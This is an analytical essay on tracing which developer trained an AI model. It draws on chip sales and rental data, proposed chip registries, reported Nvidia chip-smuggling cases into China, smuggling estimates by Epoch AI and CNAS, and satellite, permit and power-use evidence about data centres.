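The headline numbers are medians from simulations, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the ranges around them as the 5th to 95th percentiles. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference equivalent to nearly 400 clusters of 3,700 H100s. The figures count chips when the vendor delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and the chips can take months to start running. Epoch AI thinks that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

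### Who owns the chips and who uses them

For most of the biggest developers, the chip capacity they use differs widely from the capacity they own according to Epoch AI's data. The table compares ownership with the estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), all in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Developer or parent owns | Developer uses (90 per cent range) |
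|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | About 5 million, for all of Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million, for all of Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
| xAI | About 550,000 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, would hardly appear on a list of chip buyers. Google would top the list, but about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind probably uses less than half of the total.

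Ownership can mislead even for developers that own many chips. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on chips that belonged to Oracle, so an investigator who relied on ownership would have looked for that training run in the wrong company's data centres. xAI now rents all of Colossus 1, one of its two big data centres in Memphis, to Anthropic, so the same investigator might attribute to xAI any models Anthropic trains there. Nvidia also does some of the work on its own models on capacity rented from neoclouds.

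### Proposals for a register of chip owners

Several researchers have proposed an official list of who owns which chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit argued that inspectors would need a directory of chip owners to be confident that a developer had declared all its training. The same year Mauricio Baker examined how nuclear arms control methods might be used to check accounts of AI chips.

An entry in a chip registry would list the chip's identifier and model, its current owner and the people who ultimately control that owner. It would also list the date of each sale and any report that the chip had been lost, stolen or destroyed. Buyers would have to confirm each sale, because a company could otherwise claim to have sold chips it still had.

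For attribution, the most useful part of a register would be the rental records, showing who rented the chips, how many, and for what period. Without them, a register would have more accurate numbers than Epoch AI's data but still wouldn't show who rented the chips. Providers rent some machines by the hour, so a workable register would probably ignore small rentals. A developer could then try to stay below the limit by renting from many providers at once.

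Keeping such a register accurate requires checking physical chips against its entries. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2024. If 3,700 of them were not where the register listed them, an inspector who checked 2,200 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misplaced chip. At $1,000 per check, the inspection would cost $2.2 million, while the 2.7 million chips are worth more than $80 billion.

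The checks are therefore cheap, but following up discrepancies would cost more. If clerical errors made one entry in 200 wrong, the same round would turn up about eleven innocent mistakes and three real gaps, and someone would have to investigate all fourteen. The inspectors would also need permission to enter data centres in every country that had the chips, which is probably the hardest part. And a dishonest owner could copy a serial number onto another chip unless the identifier was built in and hard to forge.

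A refundable deposit could give careless owners a reason to keep their entries up to date. At 5 per cent of a $30,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,500, which the owner might get back over five years. A buyer of 3,700 chips would pay about $5.6 million in deposits at the start. The deposit wouldn't stop a seller who could make more than $1,500 a chip by diverting the chips.

Even a good register would take years to become useful for attribution, because it would include chips already sold only if their owners registered them. It also wouldn't show who had used those chips before then.

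### How far sales records narrow the list

This example assumes that the model discussed earlier, which was trained on 3,700 H100s for 90 days, appeared in 2025. It also assumes that the investigator, unlike Epoch AI, has every sales invoice for the 2.7 million Hopper chips sold in 2024.

Those chips could be divided into 730 lots of 3,700, but far fewer companies bought that many because sales were concentrated. Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000. If the unlisted owners took a quarter of the Hoppers, as they did of Nvidia's computing power overall, they had 675,000, enough for at most 182 of them to own 3,700 each. Including the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, there would be fewer than 200 owners of that many chips outside China, few enough for an investigator to write to all of them.

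This list shows where the run could have happened, but most of the places on it rent out their chips. The chips Microsoft bought in 2024 could have handled 131 runs of this size at once, each for a different customer. Renting the chips for the run would cost about $22 million at recent prices, which many companies, universities and governments that have never bought an accelerator could afford. I think the list therefore rules out almost no possible developers, unless other evidence shows that the developer used its own chips.

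 The invoices mainly tell the investigator which providers to ask for customer records.

Sales records narrow down who trained a model much more when the chip is unusual. Epoch AI attributes every TPU in use up to the end of 2025 to Google, which rented them out but did not sell them, so a model trained on TPUs in that period must have come from Google or one of its cloud customers. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips would suggest a developer in China, where Huawei appears to have sold nearly all of them.

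A new chip also limits where a run could have taken place, because few sites have it at first. Nvidia began selling the B300 in the second quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave had machines with that generation of chip running in July. If a 90-day run on thousands of B300s ended that October, it must have been at one of the first sites to receive them. A year later, knowing that a run used B300s would rule out far fewer sites. In each case the investigator must first find out which chip the developer used.

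Delivery dates can also exclude buyers of ordinary chips. CoreWeave needed about three months to put new chips to work in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. If a model came out in June, a 90-day training run must have started by early March, so a company whose first H100s arrived in late February is unlikely to have hosted it.

Invoices are also useful for checking a developer's own account. If a company claims it trained the model in 90 days on its own H100s, but the server makers' invoices account for only 1,500, the run would have taken about 222 days with those chips. Either the company got the rest another way, such as by renting them or buying them second-hand, or its account is wrong.

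## What remains of the trail when chips are smuggled

A developer whose invoices cover too few chips for its training run may have bought the rest from smugglers. Smuggling makes the run harder to trace because the seller's records list a buyer that never used the chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022. Prosecutors and reporters have since described billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware that on paper went to companies in Southeast Asia but allegedly ended up in China.

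Smuggled chips can reappear in other people's records. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so a Chinese company has little reason to hide them from its bank or Chinese customs. In four prominent cases, investigators and reporters have used loan papers, power capacity, guilty pleas and Nvidia's counts to recover part of the trail, but in none of them have they linked a chip to a model.

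### Serial numbers in Chinese loan papers

In January 2025 a Shanghai company pledged servers as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg obtained the paperwork and reported in November 2026 that 22 of them were Dell machines with Nvidia H800 chips. According to Business Today, a source familiar with the sale confirmed that the serial numbers matched servers Dell had sold to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia cloud partner.

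The serial numbers matter here because an H800 in Shanghai may have been bought legally. Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese customers, and the United States did not restrict its sale to them until 2023. Counting the chips at the site could not have shown which were bought lawfully and which were diverted.

The match was published 22 months after the loan, though comparing the two lists can't have taken long. Bloomberg needed both the Chinese filing and someone who knew what Dell had sold to whom. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pay whistleblowers who report export violations, which might bring such people forward sooner.

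The match links a sale in Singapore to a site in Shanghai and to the company that pledged the servers. How the servers reached Shanghai is still unknown, and the company that held them may have rented them to others. RedState's *Dell Sold the Servers in Singapore* (2026), an opinion piece relaying Bloomberg's findings, adds that the same paperwork lists 52 Super Micro servers with H100 or H200 chips. Super Micro told Bloomberg that it had followed US export rules when it sold them.

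With eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, these could perform about 1.6e24 FLOP in 90 days, and would need about 18 months for the 1e25 FLOP run in the earlier example. The site may have had more hardware, since a borrower lists only what it pledges as collateral.

Singapore authorities arrested Aperia's chief executive in February 2025 on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia the month of the arrest because of concerns about diversion. ServerNews' *В Сингапуре обвинили четыре фирмы в контрабанде подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA в Китай* reports that in July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies, three of them in the Aperia group, over false claims between November 2023 and February 2025 that Aperia would be the servers' end user.

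A trial may not settle where the servers went, because the charges concern what the defendants told the suppliers and prosecutors could win without proving a final destination. According to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that servers in the case had gone on to Malaysia and that it was unclear whether they had stayed there. Epoch AI puts the number of chips in the Aperia allegations at about 10,000. If the 22 traced servers are part of that total, they account for about 176 of those chips, or less than 2 per cent.

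A second match, on 30 November 2026, took much less time. Another Shanghai company had pledged a Gigabyte rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and that month's filing included serial numbers. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, looked them up and found that it had sent the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. Gigabyte says it had the necessary licences and that its contract barred the customer from reselling the rack. It has asked the customer, which it has not named, for an explanation.

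A manufacturer can therefore answer the question within weeks if someone sends it a serial number. Now that these matches are public, borrowers may start leaving the numbers out, or Chinese authorities may restrict access to the filings.

### Servers that the buyer had nowhere to run

The Super Micro case involves far more hardware. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against a Super Micro co-founder, one of the company's sales managers and an outside contractor, who are accused of conspiring to divert servers to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. It suspended the two employees, ended its relationship with the contractor and said the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of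 Nvidia hardware* (2026). The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026).

Prosecutors say about $2.5 billion of servers went to a Southeast Asian buyer they call "Company-1". Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company accounted for one of every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

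The clearest sign of trouble was how much power the servers needed. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials argue Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the necessary data-centre space, about 100 MW. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. The officials' figure looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought roughly 80,000 chips, which would draw about 110 MW at 1.4 kW each, and the newer half would need more than 1.4 kW each.

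Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag, and that a company can use servers to raise money for a data centre. That answer is fair for the first few months, but it becomes weaker if deliveries continue and the customer still has no data centre, because chips lose value quickly and a real operator would want to rent them out. A capacity check therefore needs delivery dates as well as totals.

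Visiting the customer might not have exposed the smuggling. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used false documents and thousands of dummy servers to mislead inspectors. But a dummy server draws no power, so an inspector who asked to see electricity bills, or the machines running a job, would have been harder to fool.

The alleged scheme began in 2024, about two years before the charges. US authorities had suspicions before they brought the charges. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment.

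Investigators came closer to identifying an end user here than in the other cases. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was among the final customers. Alibaba denies any business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and says that its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips. Even if the report is right, an investigator could not tell from it which model the chips trained, because Alibaba has published many models and also rents computing power to other companies.

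The amount that reached China is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that most of the buyer's orders went there, but the only explicit figure it gives is $510 million, for servers that reached China in April and May 2025.

### Relabelled chips from Houston

American investigators had an easier task in Operation Gatekeeper because the alleged smugglers worked from warehouses in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, that two other businessmen were in custody on related allegations, and that the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The company, Hao Global, shipped chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), and pleaded guilty in October 2025.

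Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) describes a case covering at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which a network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The new labels would make the shipments hard to find in trade data. They do not change the serial number that software reads from a chip, so a data centre that checked those numbers could still match its chips to the original sale.

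Prosecutors described the $160 million in chips as "either exported or awaiting exportation", according to FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring Sending Nvidia Tech*, though some press accounts treat the whole amount as smuggled. Using the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300, so roughly two-thirds may never have arrived.

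If a single buyer got all 1,776 chips, it could have trained the example model in about six months. The public account does not name a buyer. The guilty plea is strong evidence about who shipped the chips and fairly strong evidence about how many, but it provides little evidence about what happened to them afterward.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, set up an offshore unit, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, while Nvidia's own records of its sites accounted for servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000, Bloomberg reported. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the imports,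 unaccounted for in those records.

The gap could have an innocent explanation. New chips can take months to start running, so some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not yet catalogued. Epoch AI therefore puts the number diverted to China between zero and 50,000. It also thinks Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies with different suppliers, so the 50,000 should not overlap with the chips in the Super Micro servers.

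Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported by MeriTalk. The department asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities in June, when Nvidia stopped selling to the company. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, whose members need US approval to receive American exports, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open at the end of November.

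Megaspeed denies smuggling chips and says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It said in November that it was investigating its own compliance. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's founder had committed an offence over suspected false declarations about servers. Malaysia is investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary.

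The founder is also a possible link to the Shanghai site where Bloomberg traced the Dell servers. She set up the parent of the company that pledged the servers, though she gave up her shares in 2017, and Megaspeed included a picture of the site in a 2024 presentation to investors. But the 22 servers came through Aperia and don't account for any of the 50,000 GPUs.

Even the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia did find may have been available to Chinese companies. According to Shilov, the *New York Times* alleged that Megaspeed made chips available to Chinese companies as well as sending chips to China. Only Megaspeed's customer records could show whether it gave those companies access.

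### Trade and purchasing records

Investigators can also compare countries' trade figures, because the exporting and importing countries each record a legal shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be around 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by its Super Micro figures.

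Trade figures from two countries rarely agree exactly. Importers usually add freight and insurance to the value, and an exporter may record the first stop, such as Hong Kong, as the destination. Freight can't explain a sixfold gap, but a different recorded destination might explain part of it. The figures also cover ordinary servers, and they are national totals, so they don't show which companies were involved.

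The country on an invoice can also mislead investigators about where chips went. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year as of February 2025, but the Singapore government said that only 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips physically entered the country. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore.

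Public records are more detailed for smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

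The university purchases are unusual because the records name the end users, but 56 chips could complete less than a sixtieth of the example run in 90 days. So far, the records that name a user cover only dozens of chips. For tens of thousands of chips, the records identify only an intermediary or give a national total.

### Estimates of how many chips got through

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

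CNAS estimated that figure by simulating two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes from server builders or chip makers, and send part of them to China. CNAS took the number of fronts and the size of orders from press reports where it could, and assigned wide ranges to both. It also found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

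Epoch AI calculates its diversion estimate, one of its two estimates of chip smuggling through 2025, by adding up publicly alleged cases, discounting them for false or overstated claims, and scaling up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 for Super Micro and 111,000 for Megaspeed.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of each range reduces the total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and a further 20 per cent discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000. If investigators detect 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent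 it is about 610,000, and at 10 per cent it is about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the volume each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then combines this estimate with its diversion estimate, giving the diversion estimate more weight.

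| Period | CNAS, chips | Epoch AI, chips (90% range) | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

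The combined figure would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice the November 2026 remote-access rule is meant to restrict.

The two organisations' figures for 2024 are close, but this gives less support than agreement between independent estimates would, because Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and several of its inputs from CNAS. The combined range is narrower than either of Epoch AI's separate ranges partly because averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the result, even if both rely on the same mistaken assumption.

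### Whether a firm "could not have had" the chips

A developer's defenders, or an investigator narrowing a list of suspects, may argue that a Chinese company could not have trained a model because it never bought enough chips. Whether smuggled chips could have made up the shortfall depends on the size of the run. The table compares the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run at 35 per cent utilisation with Epoch AI's estimates of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

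| Size of run | H100s needed | Power | Share of low estimate (290,000) | Share of median (660,000) | Share of high estimate (1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 3,700 | 5 MW | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1e26 FLOP | 37,000 | 51 MW | 13% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| 1e27 FLOP | 370,000 | 510 MW | 128% | 56% | 23% |

The argument that a company had too few chips for a training run fails at 1e25 FLOP, even on the low estimate of smuggling. A company with 500 H100s on its books would need another 3,200, about 1 per cent of the smallest smuggled total that Epoch AI thinks plausible. The argument still has force at 1e27 FLOP, because a company without a large legal supply would need more than half of all the smuggled chips on the median estimate. For runs between those sizes, it depends on whether the true number of smuggled chips is near the low or high end of the range, and the investigator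 has no good way to tell.

The estimates don't show that any particular company had smuggled chips. Epoch AI reports that vendors interviewed by the *New York Times* in 2024 described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one of 2,000. At 250 chips an order, a developer would need about 15 orders to collect 3,700. A larger purchase might attract attention. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Allegations about the chips used by DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, therefore need evidence about those companies, because a national total is consistent with almost any claim about a single company.

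To rule out a Chinese suspect, an investigator needs a limit on the company's computing capacity that smuggling can't raise, and electricity may provide one. Smuggled H100s draw as much power as legal ones, so a company whose sites could supply only 1 MW in total could not have run 3,700 H100s there.

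## Satellite images, site records and electricity use

A limit based on electricity helps only if the investigator can find out how much power a suspect's sites have. She can often do this without the owner's help if the sites are large data centres, because these need outdoor cooling equipment and owners usually need permits to build them.

### From cooling equipment to a number of chips

Epoch AI publishes a database of large AI data centres, mostly in the United States, along with its method. It finds sites through company announcements, local news, social media and other databases. If it knows only the county, its analysts search satellite images for freshly cleared land and then for buildings they recognise. An image can sometimes identify the owner too. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts found the site and confirmed it by comparing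 its buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so analysts look for rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, lines of backup generators, and a nearby substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

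The cooling units matter most, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the owner has to remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that predict a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. Counting the fans takes an image with pixels of about 30 cm or less. The rest is arithmetic:

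IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The two overheads in the second line cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment in the building. For an H100 they are 1.82 and 1.14, so each 700 W chip accounts for about 1.45 kW of IT power. By this method, the 3,700 H100s in the earlier example need 5.4 MW, close to the 5 MW calculated there.

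Epoch AI used cooling towers to estimate the IT power of a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It counted seven towers in a satellite image, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total site power, which Epoch AI assumes is at most 1.2 times the IT power for a hyperscaler. The building's IT power is therefore somewhere between 175 and 210 MW.

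Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the whole site 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, made up of four types of Google's own chips. It lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user "speculative".

### How far off the estimates can be

An investigator should expect a worse match elsewhere than in Omaha. A cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that four in five of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

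Larger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

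The second formula adds more uncertainty because the type of chip is usually unknown. Epoch AI infers it from who owns the building and when it opened, using its estimates of which companies bought which chips. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds B200s. The chip count therefore depends on the sales estimates described earlier, so an investigator can't use it to confirm them independently. She also can't infer the chip type this way if she doesn't know who owns the building.

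A site's computing power per megawatt depends heavily on the age of its chips. Omaha now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. An investigator who knew a site's IT power exactly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could misjudge its computing power by almost a factor of three.

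### Permits, announcements and construction dates

In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit. The application often gives the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings, the address and the owner. Generator capacity is a rough guide to a site's peak power, though some of the largest AI sites have far too little backup to run at full load.

Several rough sources can together give a fairly good estimate of a site's power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources, including reports of the capacity and its own models of the cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

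Investigators can use images to check company statements and permits. Khazna, a data-centre company in the UAE, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from 3 April that showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photograph showed 35 by April 2025. An investigator who relied on the permits would have underestimated the power available there.

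Archived satellite images are particularly useful for investigating a training run after the fact. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days, and anyone can download the pictures, so an investigator can work out when a site was cleared, when the roof went on and roughly when construction ended. If she also has a model's release date, she can calculate how much computation the site could have done between the end of construction and the release. Suppose the cooling units appeared in January and the model came out 150 days later. A 1e25 FLOP run would have needed about 2,200 H100s throughout that period, or 3.2 MW of IT power. If she estimated that the cooling equipment could support only 1 MW, the site could not have hosted the whole run, even if the true figure was 2 MW.

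### Tenders for restricted chips in western China

Chinese planning documents can be more specific than American permits, because some name the chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, had approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024 that planned to use more than 115,000 restricted H100 and H200 chips. Bloomberg took the figure from investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70 per cent of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was to go into one state-owned centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

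The number and type of chips came from the documents. On the ground, Bloomberg could confirm a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. None of this shows that the chips arrived, and the project documents contain no explanation of how the developers would get them, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg*, another account of the investigation.

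People familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 such processors, and US officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. Nvidia said that building a data centre with smuggled chips was inefficient and that it did not service or repair them. Epoch AI later estimated that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, which makes the plan look less far-fetched, though buyers across China would have been competing for those chips.

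An investigator could test part of the plan with a later satellite image. The 80,500 chips at Yiwu would draw about 117 MW of IT power, and cooling them would take four or five towers like those in Omaha, or many more of the smaller air-cooled units. If the finished site had cooling for only 20 MW, most of the chips could not be running there. If it had enough cooling for all of them, the investigator would still not know whether the halls held Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or empty racks.

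Baptista, a Reuters reporter, reviewed newer documents in November 2026 and found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* describes projects at very different stages. A 6.2 billion yuan centre in Fujian province was still looking for commercial partners. In Gansu province, a company had awarded a construction contract for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia processors, but the documents do not show that the chips were delivered. In Wuxi, the city government had announced that a cluster of H800s was already in operation.

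An announcement that a cluster is running is much better evidence than a tender, because a developer who wants official approval, a bank loan or the free electricity that Xinjiang officials were offering has a reason to specify the best chips in a tender, whether or not it can get them. Disclosures to investors are also useful, since a company can face penalties for false ones. Baptista found one from Damingcheng, a company listed in Shanghai, about an H800 cluster and a 759 million yuan contract for its computing services. The contract ended early, but an investigator could use it to look for the customer as well as the site.

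Some documents name a planned tenant. Nyocor, an energy company, intended to install 250 H100 servers, about 2,000 chips, and lease them to Infinigence AI. But The Decoder describes Infinigence as wanting to make computing power as widely available as water or electricity, so the developer using the chips might be one of its customers. Press accounts also mentioned DeepSeek as the kind of company expected to train models at these sites, but this is much weaker evidence than a lease.

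### What electricity data can add

Images show how much power a site could draw, but an investigator needs electricity data to learn how much it drew and when. Utilities sometimes publish the capacity of a large connection. The Memphis utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus, would probably get another 150 MW that autumn, and was having a new substation built to carry it. Consumption records are normally confidential, so an investigator would need a court order or the customer's consent. In China, where state companies run almost all of the grid, a foreign investigator has little chance of getting them.

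Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre has started operating and what cooling and power equipment it uses. A warm cooling tower is good evidence that machines are running, but it doesn't show whether they are training a model or doing other work. Someone also has to fly the drone close to the site.

Power use also gives a finer signal, because the chips in a training cluster work in sync. They calculate at nearly full power and draw less while they exchange results, so the cluster's power use rises and falls with every training step, typically every few seconds or less. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in 2025, using data from real training jobs, because they worried that a large swing at the wrong frequency could damage grid equipment. Meta's engineers wrote in 2024 that when tens of thousands of GPUs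 paused together, for instance to save a copy of the weights, power use could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

The swings at a 5 MW site would be much smaller. The 3,700 chips draw at most 2.6 MW, so if each fell to half power during the exchange, the load would swing by about 1.3 MW. The operator could easily measure this. The utility could see it only with a fast meter on that customer's line, because an ordinary meter's 15-minute readings would each average out hundreds of steps. Operators also have good reason to smooth the load with batteries, or with the energy storage that Nvidia builds into its GB300 machines, because this protects the grid, and smoothing can hide the pattern unintentionally.

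*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a fairly hopeful assessment of classifying computing work from power draw and traffic between chips. It suggests that inspectors could have a working system in under two years if they had equipment at the site and brief access to the code to label examples. An investigator outside the site has neither the equipment nor the access to code.

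Slower events, such as crashes, may be more useful to an investigator. Large runs crash often; Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or nearly nine a day. When a run that fills a site stops for half an hour, even a meter that records use every 15 minutes should show the drop. With the developer's crash log and the utility's readings, she could check whether the times matched. A few dozen matches would be strong evidence that the run took place at that site, a link that a provider's billing records usually can't establish.

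### A 5 MW run at large and small sites

How visible the run is depends mostly on what else is happening at the site.

| Site | Power | Share the example run would take |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | About 300 MW | About 2% |
| Yiwu, as planned | 117 MW (IT power) | About 5% |
| Inner Mongolia, 625 H200 servers, as planned | 7.3 MW (IT power) | About 75% |
| Gansu, 3,072 H100s or H200s, as planned | 4.5 MW (IT power) | All of it, for about 108 days |

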